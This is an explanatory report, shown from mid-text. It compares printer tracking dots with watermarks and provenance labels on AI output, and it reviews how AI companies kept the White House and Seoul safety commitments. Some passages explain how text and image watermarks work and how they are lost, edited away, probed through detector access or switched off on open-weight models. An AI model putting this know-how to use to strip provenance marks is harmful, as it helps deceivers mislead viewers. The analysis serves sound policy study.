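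TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) describes the dots as a feature of "almost all color prints", but the study did not measure the percentage. Its sample of 141 machines also wasn't a survey of printers on sale in 2018, because part of it came from a German research institute that had studied the dots in 2005. The evidence suggests that most major manufacturers marked at least some of their color laser printers, but it doesn't establish what share of the machines in use leave a mark.

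### Why printers without dots didn't take over

The dots use hardly any toner and buyers couldn't see them, so a manufacturer would have gained very little by leaving them out. The central banks provided the banknote software free and worked with manufacturers to make sure it didn't slow their products down. Even a company focused on short-term profit therefore had no reason to drop either measure.

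The central banks also paid much of the cost of developing the safeguard they wanted. In 1998 they provisionally budgeted $1.5 million for Digimarc's research and agreed to share such costs according to the size of each country's economy. DNA suppliers, by contrast, have to pay for their own screening.

Secrecy also removed a reason for manufacturers to leave the dots out, because until a Dutch journalist wrote about them in 2004, customers who would have objected didn't know to look for a printer without them. EFF's list then made it possible to choose one. EFF also offered to publish a statement from any manufacturer that its printers didn't add tracking information, but the list includes no such statement. A company might well hesitate to advertise a printer that the police can't trace, because the advertisement would appeal to forgers as well as people who value privacy.

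The small number of manufacturers helped. In the early 1990s the industry was almost entirely Japanese, and the central banks could deal with it through one association. When the Secret Service thought a company was answering too slowly, it could complain to that association. It would be hard to deal with more than 700 DNA suppliers this way.

Governments could also have punished a defector alone, by refusing to buy its office machines or by blocking their import. Governments are large customers, and losing their orders or access to a country's market would cost a manufacturer far more than adding the dots. But Oki and Samsung sold printers without visible dots. Either the threat was weaker than Anzuoni's insiders suggest, or those printers carried a code that EFF couldn't see.

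### The privacy objection

The dots mark every color page, whether it is a forged banknote or a political leaflet. In a paper on the project, EFF argued that a government could use them to identify the author of an anonymous pamphlet without a court order and without telling anyone. Printer owners hadn't agreed to this, and most didn't know about it. The law also didn't restrict what police forces or companies could do with the information, or stop the Secret Service from sharing the code with foreign governments.

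Lorelei Pagano, a counterfeiting specialist at the Secret Service, replied that the agency used the dots only in criminal cases. Crean told EFF that Xerox considered each request separately and identified machines only when the document was suspected currency. John Morris of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, told Tuohey that such assurances meant little without a statute behind them.

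Later events in Europe support Morris. Dutch police were already using the dots in 2004 to find people who forged railway tickets. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that by 2007 Europol, the European Union's police agency, was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros. So the use of the dots had spread well beyond money, and no law had to change for that to happen. This doesn't show that the police were hunting pamphleteers, because many of those documents may also have been forgeries.

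The most famous suspected case is that of Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency whom the FBI arrested in 2017 for leaking a secret report. A news website had sent the agency scans of the printed pages, and the scans showed the dots. Security experts suggested that the dots helped to identify her, but official statements about the arrest didn't mention them, so their role is unproven.

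European officials acknowledged the objection but did little about it. The digital rights network EDRi reported that the Dutch economics minister agreed that manufacturers should inform their customers but did not oblige them to. In *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission* (Frattini, 2008), the EU's justice commissioner said he knew of no specific national or European law on the dots. He thought that they might violate the right to privacy where they made it possible to identify someone.

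The objection applies much less to banknote detection, which stops a particular act and doesn't mark the user's other work. The CBCDG says that the software can't track anyone and that independent tests have confirmed this.

### What a determined forger can still do

As far as EFF knows, inkjet printers don't deliberately add their serial numbers to a page. A forger who knows about the dots can use an inkjet, or buy a second-hand laser printer so that the manufacturer's records lead to the previous owner. The Dresden researchers released a free tool that masks the four patterns they had decoded. But when Anzuoni tried it on pages from two Xerox printers, it found no code, even though the dots were visible under ultraviolet light.

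The dots that printers add to pages probably deterred almost no one while they were secret. They helped the police catch forgers afterwards, mainly careless ones who used their own office machine. Banknote detection stops even people who have never heard of it, such as a teenager who tries to scan a note at home.

A single company that leaves out banknote detection doesn't necessarily defeat the whole system. If scanners, image editors and printers all had detectors, a forger would need one of each without a detector. If 80 percent of each kind had one, a person using whatever equipment was at hand would get past all three 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but a professional who chose equipment without detectors would succeed every time. In 1998 the central bankers were already unsure how well the software would resist hacking, and the CBCDG describes it as one layer of protection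 among several.

Forgers who get past the printer controls do limited damage, because they have to make and spend each note separately, and shopkeepers can still check the paper and other security features. The CBCDG says counterfeiting remains low, though that may be due as much to better banknotes as to the controls in printers.

### The five questions

1. **How many firms matter?** Fewer than two dozen manufacturers made most of the color laser printers that researchers tested. Banknote detection also depends on companies that make scanners and image editors, and the number that have adopted it is secret.
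2. **Can defection be seen?** Since 2004 anyone with a blue light and a magnifying glass has been able to look for yellow dots. A printer without them may still carry another code. Central banks and the police can tell when a manufacturer is slow to help.
3. **What does compliance cost?** It costs manufacturers almost nothing. Their association paid for the early tracing system, and the central banks paid to develop the banknote watermark. Printer users bear the main cost of the dots, in lost privacy.
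4. **How much harm can one defector do?** One manufacturer can give careful forgers a machine that the police can't trace by its dots, but inkjet printers give them that already. The harm grows with the number of forged notes, so a few clever forgers don't undo the protection against many casual ones.
5. **What sanction or backstop exists?** Manufacturers had reason to fear that governments would keep unmarked machines out of their markets or buy from someone else, though there is no clear case of a government doing so. Forgery is also a crime whatever equipment the forger uses, so the police can pursue the forger even when a manufacturer has left out the safeguard.

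## Watermarks and provenance labels on AI output

AI companies now use hidden signals to link pictures, sound and text to the model that made them, much as a color printer's yellow dots link a page to a machine. A provenance standard is an agreed way to record where content came from, using a signed note attached to the file, a watermark in the content itself, or both. It can help people find out that an image came from an AI model, or that a photograph came from a news agency's camera.

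Companies in the United States and Europe began marking AI output voluntarily in the early 2020s. Since August 2026, European Union law has required any company that offers generative AI there to do so. Comparing the years before and after that date gives some idea of what a law adds to a voluntary standard.

### A signed note attached to the file

Most companies that attach a signed note use C2PA, an open standard named after the group that developed it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its developers often compare it to a nutrition label, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Big Tech’s watermarking plans are some welcome good news* (2024).

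When an AI model makes an image, the company's software writes a short record called a manifest, which can give the program's name, the time, and the fact that AI made the image. The software also uses a formula to turn the image data into a hash, a long number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It adds the hash to the manifest and signs the manifest with a secret digital key. A certificate from an outside authority connects the key to the company.

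To check the image, a viewer's program recalculates its hash. If it matches the hash in the manifest, the image has not changed since the company signed it. The program then checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record, so the file builds up a history.

A valid signature identifies who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. Fernandez (2026), in *Filigrane IA*, points out that neither signed notes nor watermarks prove that content is accurate or that AI made all of it. The standard has a penalty for unreliable signers. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its camera models after a user got the camera to sign a picture from another source.

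A provenance note is easy to lose because it is separate from the image data. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, converting a file to another format, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the note. Many social networks also drop it when they compress uploaded files. The note can therefore disappear without anyone intending to deceive, and the resulting file looks like the billions that never had one.

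### A signal in the image

A watermark stays with an image because it is part of the image. The most widely used is Google DeepMind's SynthID. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes an encoder that makes small changes to pixels across the whole image, too faint for a person to see, and a decoder that looks for the pattern those changes form. Developers can train the two together on cropped, compressed or filtered images, so that the encoder learns to make patterns that survive such processing.

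The decoder produces a score, and the company chooses how high the score must be to count as a detection. A lower threshold finds more of the marked images but also flags more ordinary photographs. In an October 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers tested a version of SynthID for outside partners against the worst of a range of image alterations. With the threshold set to flag 0.1 percent of unmarked images by mistake, the detector found 99.72 percent of the marked ones, compared with 83.37 percent for the next best method. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) notes that these are Google's own results and that its public detector uses a different version. Google also warns users that no signal is completely robust.

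Signed notes and watermarks work better together. Suppose that 30 percent of notes and 90 percent of watermarks survive being posted on social media, and that losing one doesn't make losing the other more likely. Only 7 percent of images will then lose both (0.7 × 0.1). According to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, a surviving watermark can also help recover a lost note, because it may contain an identifier that points to the original record.

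### A signal in the text

Text copied from a chat window has no metadata and no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark has to affect the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. For example, either "overcast" or "grey" could reasonably follow "The weather today was cold and".

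Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark changes only the source of randomness in word choice. The software settles each choice using a secret key and the previous few words instead of an ordinary random number. It may pick "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next, but anyone with the key can work out which words it favored at each point.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in Nature in 2024. The software draws several candidate words according to the model's probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, it uses the key and the preceding words to give every candidate a score, usually 0 or 1. The higher-scoring candidate advances, with ties broken at random. The winner is always a word the model might have chosen anyway, but over a long passage the winners have higher scores than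 chance would produce.

The detector needs only the text and the key to recalculate the scores and check whether they are too high to be due to chance. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a paragraph that has eight places where another word would have fitted. In the watermarked version, seven of the eight words match the key, compared with four in ordinary text.

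If each word in ordinary text has an even chance of matching the watermark, at least 7 of 8 words will match by luck 3.5 percent of the time. A university that treated this as proof would wrongly accuse 35 of every 1,000 students who wrote a passage of that length themselves. In a passage ten times as long, the chance that at least 70 of 80 words will match by luck is less than one in a hundred billion.

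A text watermark is much more reliable on a long essay than on a short message. It also works less well on computer code and factual statements, where often only one word is right. Light editing probably leaves enough of the watermark to detect, while a complete rewrite removes it. Because each company has its own key, Anthropic's detector can't detect text from a rival's model.

### Who marks what

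Google puts its SynthID watermark on images, video, sound and text. By May 2026 it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Rijo. OpenAI began adding C2PA provenance metadata to images in 2024 and has since added SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, Nvidia, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice generator ElevenLabs among Google's other partners.

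Competitors rarely adopt one company's safeguard, but a shared watermark lets one detector check content from several of them. Google opened its detector to the public on 6 October 2026. It recognised marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, though not yet from every partner. Voss (2026) adds in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* that the detector does not cover most output from open-source models.

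Text watermarks spread more slowly. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found a text watermark at Google but none at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic announced one in August 2026 and had added it to most of its models by November. OpenAI still had no text watermark in September 2026 but planned to introduce one, according to AInauten's *AI Models Are Watermarking Text*.

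The European Commission's list of signatories to its code of practice is the best public list of companies that have promised to mark their output. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part for companies that provide AI. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. The list did not include Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI, the image generator Midjourney, or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

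A company that isn't on the list may still mark its output. Nvidia hadn't signed either, but it uses SynthID. A company can also sign and then mark its output badly.

Camera makers use C2PA to show that a photograph is real. Leica sold the first camera with built-in signing in 2023. Sony, Nikon and Canon have since offered it on some models, and Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every photo by default. Most cameras and phones in use don't support signing, so an unsigned photograph is still normal.

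### Marks that never reach the viewer

Marking an AI image well doesn't help viewers if the website where they see it ignores the mark. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, reports that in a March 2026 audit by the publication Indicator, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta owns Instagram and had labelled those images with a standard metadata field, which the other platforms apparently didn't read.

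Platforms had also done badly in earlier tests. In 2025 Indicator found that they correctly labelled only about 30 percent of 516 test posts. That October The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA data to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin. These audits used small samples, and platforms may have improved since. But the audits show that a safeguard can fail even if every AI company complies, because it also depends on platforms to label the content.

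A platform has little to gain from that step. It has to build software to read other companies' marks, and it may annoy users whose pictures it labels. The benefit goes to viewers, who may not notice that a label is missing. Ball (2026) similarly criticizes the EU's rules in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, because a company can fully comply with a mark that only machines can read, and a person who receives the image in a group chat still learns nothing from the mark.

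### When users run the model themselves

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and change it. Companies normally add marks with software on their own servers, but a person who runs a model on their own computer controls the software and can switch the marking off. Developers can try to build a watermark into the parameters instead, but users can change those too.

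Signing is also difficult on a user's computer, because the secret key would have to be there. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) makes an exception for such cases in its rules on protecting keys. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, named open-weight models as one of four areas where an earlier draft of the code needed strengthening.

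Several of the code's signatories, including Mistral, Meta and Black Forest Labs, have published open-weight models. Even if these companies mark everything their own services produce, other people can use the models to make unmarked pictures. This can happen without any company refusing to sign the code, leaving it or breaking it. Companies also cannot take back models that people have already downloaded, so unmarked generators would remain in use even if every AI company agreed to mark its output.

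DNA synthesis has a similar problem with benchtop machines, which let a laboratory avoid the suppliers that screen orders. But these machines are expensive and laboratories have to buy them from someone, while an image model is a file that people can copy for free.

### What a missing mark tells you

Suppose a newspaper's picture desk receives 1,000 images, and AI made 500 of them. Eighty percent of the AI images come from generators that add a watermark, so 400 start with one. If 90 percent of those watermarks survive compression and editing, the detector finds 360 of the 500 AI images.

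That leaves the 500 real photographs and the 140 AI images that the detector missed, or 640 images without a detectable mark. An editor who picks one of these at random has a 22 percent chance (140 in 640) of picking an AI image. Before the test the chance was 50 percent, so a missing mark is some evidence that an image is real, but not enough to justify publishing it.

If every generator added a watermark, the detector would find 450 of the 500 AI images. The other 50 would be among 550 unmarked images, so the chance that an unmarked image is AI-generated would fall to 9 percent. Wider adoption helps a good deal in this example because people chose their generators for ordinary reasons such as price and quality.

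People who want to deceive the newspaper are more likely to choose generators that don't add a watermark. In the earlier example, where 80 percent of AI images have a watermark, 50 of the 500 might be deliberate fakes. The detector would catch 36 of those 50 if their makers used the same mix of generators as everyone else, but none if they all used generators that don't add a watermark.

In both cases, the detector would find 360 AI images in total, and 22 percent of the unmarked images would be AI-made. An audit that counted how many AI images had marks would show no change, even though the detector no longer caught any of the fakes the newspaper most wanted to find.

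As with DNA screening, wider watermark coverage doesn't stop people who know where the gaps are. It could also make things worse, because as marks become more common, readers may start to assume that an unmarked picture is real, which would help a forger whose generator doesn't add marks.

A detected watermark remains good evidence that an image is AI-generated, even if some other generator doesn't mark its output. At the false alarm rate in DeepMind's test, the detector would wrongly flag about one in every 1,000 real photographs. In the newspaper's case, it would make an average of half a false detection alongside the 360 correct ones.

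Watermarks and provenance labels can therefore still confirm an image's origin when one lab defects. A news agency can show that a photograph came from its own camera, and a platform can label images that came from Google's models, whatever other companies do. Marks can also identify AI images that people pass on without realising what they are, since those people had no reason to avoid a marked generator. But even one easily available unmarked generator makes it unsafe to infer that an image is authentic because it has no mark.

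### The watermark OpenAI kept back

Adding a watermark takes few resources. Anthropic reports that its text watermark has a negligible effect on speed and uses no extra tokens. AI companies were instead worried about losing customers.

OpenAI had a working text watermark by 2023 but didn't release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed in April 2023 said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. In another survey that OpenAI commissioned the same month, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. So although the public wanted the safeguard, the first company to adopt it risked losing customers.

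People don't always do what they say they will in surveys, and OpenAI gave other reasons. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the company worried that people could get around the watermark by altering whole texts, and that it might stigmatise non-native English speakers. Both concerns are reasonable, though a company that expected to lose customers would have had a motive to emphasise them.

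Google had meanwhile begun to watermark text from its Gemini models. It served watermarked answers to some users and found that their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't differ significantly from those given to ordinary answers. This suggests that the watermark doesn't make the writing noticeably worse, but it doesn't resolve OpenAI's worry about customers who know about the watermark and don't want anyone to find out that they used AI.

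Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 was a better test of that. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) objected that a writing tool shouldn't give up any clarity or quality for hidden clues. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* similarly complained that AI companies treat words as interchangeable. In *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) argued against the fear that the watermark would be a "scarlet letter" for anyone who uses AI.

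The watermark contains nothing about the user, but the fear of stigma has some basis. Anthropic acknowledges that the detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation has the watermark throughout, because Claude chooses every word. If a student wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it, the detector couldn't distinguish it from an essay that Claude wrote entirely. This is similar to OpenAI's concern about non-native speakers.

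Anthropic kept the watermark and extended it to older models over the following months. But it acted when EU law was about to impose the same duty on its rivals, so unhappy customers had fewer alternatives. Its experience suggests that the burden was tolerable once competitors had to bear it too, but doesn't show that a company could have done this alone in 2023.

Anthropic also restricts who can use its text detector. In November 2026 it was open to organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, and to businesses that need it to comply with the law. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains that AI companies keep tight control of detectors and keys because someone with unlimited access could keep changing a text until the watermark disappeared. The restriction probably also reduces false accusations, but it leaves most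 readers unable to check a text for the watermark.

### The EU's duty to mark AI content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while those already on the market had until 2 December. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

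The code of practice sets out in detail how companies can comply. Signatories must normally use both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and passages under 200 tokens need neither. Signatories must also provide a way to detect their marks, generally free of charge, though they may limit access to text detectors to verified experts. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) adds that by 2 February 2027 signatories must make their watermark detection work with other companies' systems, for example through a shared detector.

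Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must mark AI output either way. A company that doesn't sign has to prove to regulators that its own method is good enough, and European Commission guidance warns that authorities in different countries will assess this separately. If a company signs, regulators will concentrate on whether it follows the code. Joining is therefore more convenient than staying out, which is the reverse of the usual free-rider problem.

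The fine is large but might not be enough by itself. A company that expected to lose 10 percent of its revenue by marking its output would do better to pay a 3 percent fine every year. Two other parts of the law make that choice less likely. Rivals also have to mark their output, so fewer customers would leave, and regulators can do more than impose fines. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that Poland's enforcement office, which opened on 28 October and was the first in the EU to be fully set up, can order a company to stop using a system.

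It is too early to know how strictly regulators will apply the law, since the deadline for older systems passed only at the start of December 2026. The EU also hadn't finished its technical standards for marking and detection by then. A company can still argue about what counts as an adequate mark, particularly for text.

The law has already affected people outside Europe. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a reliable way to limit it to one region. If other companies have the same problem, a rule for the EU market will cover much of the world's AI output. But a company that can separate out its European customers could sell an unmarked service elsewhere, and one that doesn't do business in the EU has no duty under this law.

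### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act took effect the same week as the EU's rules, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It applies to AI systems that generate images, video or sound and have more than a million monthly users, but it doesn't cover text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in their systems' output and offer a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

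Amendments from 2025 extend the act to online platforms, websites that host AI models, and device makers. From January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data in the files people upload and show it to users, which could help with the gaps that Indicator found. Websites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer any that leave out the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users record a photograph's origin. The hosting rule is the most direct attempt to deal with open-weight models, though it does nothing about copies that people already have or can get from websites elsewhere.

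China's rules on labelling AI-made content have applied since 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on content that might confuse or mislead the public, and hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users when content is AI-made or appears to be. A provider may omit the visible label if the user asks it to and accepts responsibility for labelling the content, but the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. DeepSeek and Alibaba therefore have a legal duty to label content in China even though neither has signed the EU code.

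Companies adopted marks before any of these laws applied, without waiting for all their rivals. By early 2026, C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates, though many image generators had little incentive to use it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. Membership could still grow because a signed photograph is useful to the company that signs it, even if other companies don't sign theirs. Text watermarks offered the individual company much less, and Google was the only leading American lab to use them until a law was on the way.

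### The five questions

1. **How many firms matter?** To confirm where something came from, it is enough that the company behind it added a mark and that someone checks it. To trust content because it has no mark, people would need every generator in the world to add one, including copies of open-weight models on private computers.
2. **Can defection be seen?** Anyone can make an image with a company's generator and check it with a public detector, if the company has one. Text is harder, because companies restrict access to their detectors. Nobody can see how many people have switched off marking on their own machines.
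3. **What does compliance cost?** The marks themselves cost very little. Companies feared losing customers to rivals that didn't mark, but that fear carries less weight now that the law covers those rivals too.
4. **How much harm can one defector do?** A single unmarked generator can serve every deceiver who knows about it, so a missing mark proves nothing about a suspicious image. It does no harm to the marks on other companies' content.
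5. **What sanction or backstop exists?** The EU can fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, and California and China have laws of their own. A C2PA signer can lose its certificate. None of these penalties does much to stop a person who has already downloaded a model and runs it without marks.

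## The White House and Seoul safety commitments

In July 2023, seven American AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the White House, including one to mark AI-made pictures and sound. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In May 2024, 16 companies made a further set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Neither agreement included a penalty for breaking it.

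### What the companies promised the White House

The companies agreed to test their models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to let outsiders test them too. They would share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights (the parameters needed to run a copy of a model) and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to mark AI-made images and sound, publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

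The White House's July commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. A company whose next model was less powerful than GPT-4 had therefore promised nothing about it. In September the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until laws on the same subjects took effect. The promises were not withdrawn after President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but no one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

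### How 16 companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored each company separately, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

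The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 25 out of 30 (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest with 4 (13 percent), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September.

Signing early probably doesn't explain the July companies' higher scores. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' trade association, and they averaged 74 percent. Inflection, the only one outside it, scored 37 percent, below the September average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices already fitted the promises better. The forum also publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, so membership may have helped.

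The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. The study looked for security measures around the weights, a programme against insider threats, and limits on which employees had access. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two out of three each.

### Failing to comply and failing to disclose

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Apart from the reports on their models, the companies hadn't promised to publish anything about how they complied. A company might guard its weights well and keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories also developed few models of their own, and Meta published the weights of its main models anyway. We therefore can't infer from the 17 percent how many companies were careless, only how little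 outsiders knew about security.

Silence about some of the other promises is harder to excuse. A reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, yet eight companies scored zero on that promise and the average score was 34 percent. A company that promised a public report has probably broken that promise if the public can't find one.

Some of the high scores are misleading too. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking images and sound, partly because those that made no image or sound models got full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any promise, even though Apple, one of the eight, scored zero.

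All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. The researchers found a satisfactory arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government at only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Chemical companies in Responsible Care likewise seem to have done most where doing so served their own interests. But the AI study has no scores from before the promises, so it can't show which practices the companies would have adopted anyway.

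### What the companies promised at Seoul

Each company that signed the Seoul agreement had to publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, before the next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Outsiders could check this more easily than the White House commitments. The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later, but DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

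The full text is in the AGORA database of AI policies, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If it could not, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", a commitment missing from the White House promises.

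The companies chose their own thresholds, however, and could change their approach as long as they publicly explained why. They could also withhold details that would reveal too much sensitive commercial information. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement but gave themselves no power to enforce it.

Governments already had reason to doubt that companies would follow through. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

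### Who published a framework

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and that the summit agreement drew on them. By March 2025, twelve companies had frameworks, according to METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The other nine were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

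xAI missed the deadline, since its framework was still a draft in March. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced nine days after the deadline that ten of the 16 original signatories had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. It counted Meta among them, so in its view publishing a document wasn't always enough. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

The total was still twelve in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as signatories that had published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Eight of the 20 signatories were therefore ten months past the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026.

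Anyone could see that these nominal members hadn't complied, because a missing framework is as visible as a missing signature.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

The companies that did publish are harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on its 65 criteria ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Low scores are partly to be expected in such a young field, but the 54 percent figure suggests that companies could have done much better with methods already in use.

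Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. The frameworks also described risks as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them. An outsider can't easily show that a company broke a promise worded like that.

Some frameworks don't contain the central promise of the Seoul agreement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which frameworks set conditions for halting a model's deployment and which set them for halting its development. Only six of the 20 signatories had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By mid-2026, four of those six had weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

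It can also be unclear whether a particular release broke the agreement. The signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but the text doesn't define "deploying". In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing a model only after OpenAI's staff had used it widely for some time. That timing was fine if deployment means release to the public, but the outside tests came too late if it includes use inside the company. Even then, OpenAI could argue that its own tests were enough, because the agreement called for outside tests only "as appropriate".

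### The state of the pledges in 2026

The most recent broad comparison is the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI policy then graded the companies in six areas. The institute averaged their grades, weighting each area equally, to give each company a score out of 4.3.

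| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Overall grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

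Signing is a weak predictor of a company's score. Z.ai and Mistral, which signed but never published a framework, average about 0.6. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, average about 0.7. Publishing a framework didn't guarantee a good grade either, since xAI published one and got an F. These comparisons involve very few companies, but they provide no evidence that nominal members behave better than outsiders.

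The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group and is not neutral about these companies. When it released the index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports. Companies earn credit on one of the 37 indicators for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and on another for answering the institute's own questionnaire. A careful company could reasonably decline to do either.

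The outside panel reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The institute chose the experts, and one of them runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

The index has the same disclosure problem as the study of the White House promises. Most of its evidence comes from the companies, and the institute concedes that it can't independently verify their claims. The index credits Anthropic and Meta with having put most of their frameworks into practice, but in Anthropic's case at least, the evidence is the company's own answer to the questionnaire. The four companies that didn't answer finished in the bottom four places, narrowly behind Z.ai, and some of the gap may reflect missing information.

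Chinese companies may look worse than they are for another reason. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that publishing one's own safety rules is much less common in Chinese corporate culture and that companies there rely more on government regulation. The 2026 edition gave the experts a summary of Chinese law to help them allow for this.

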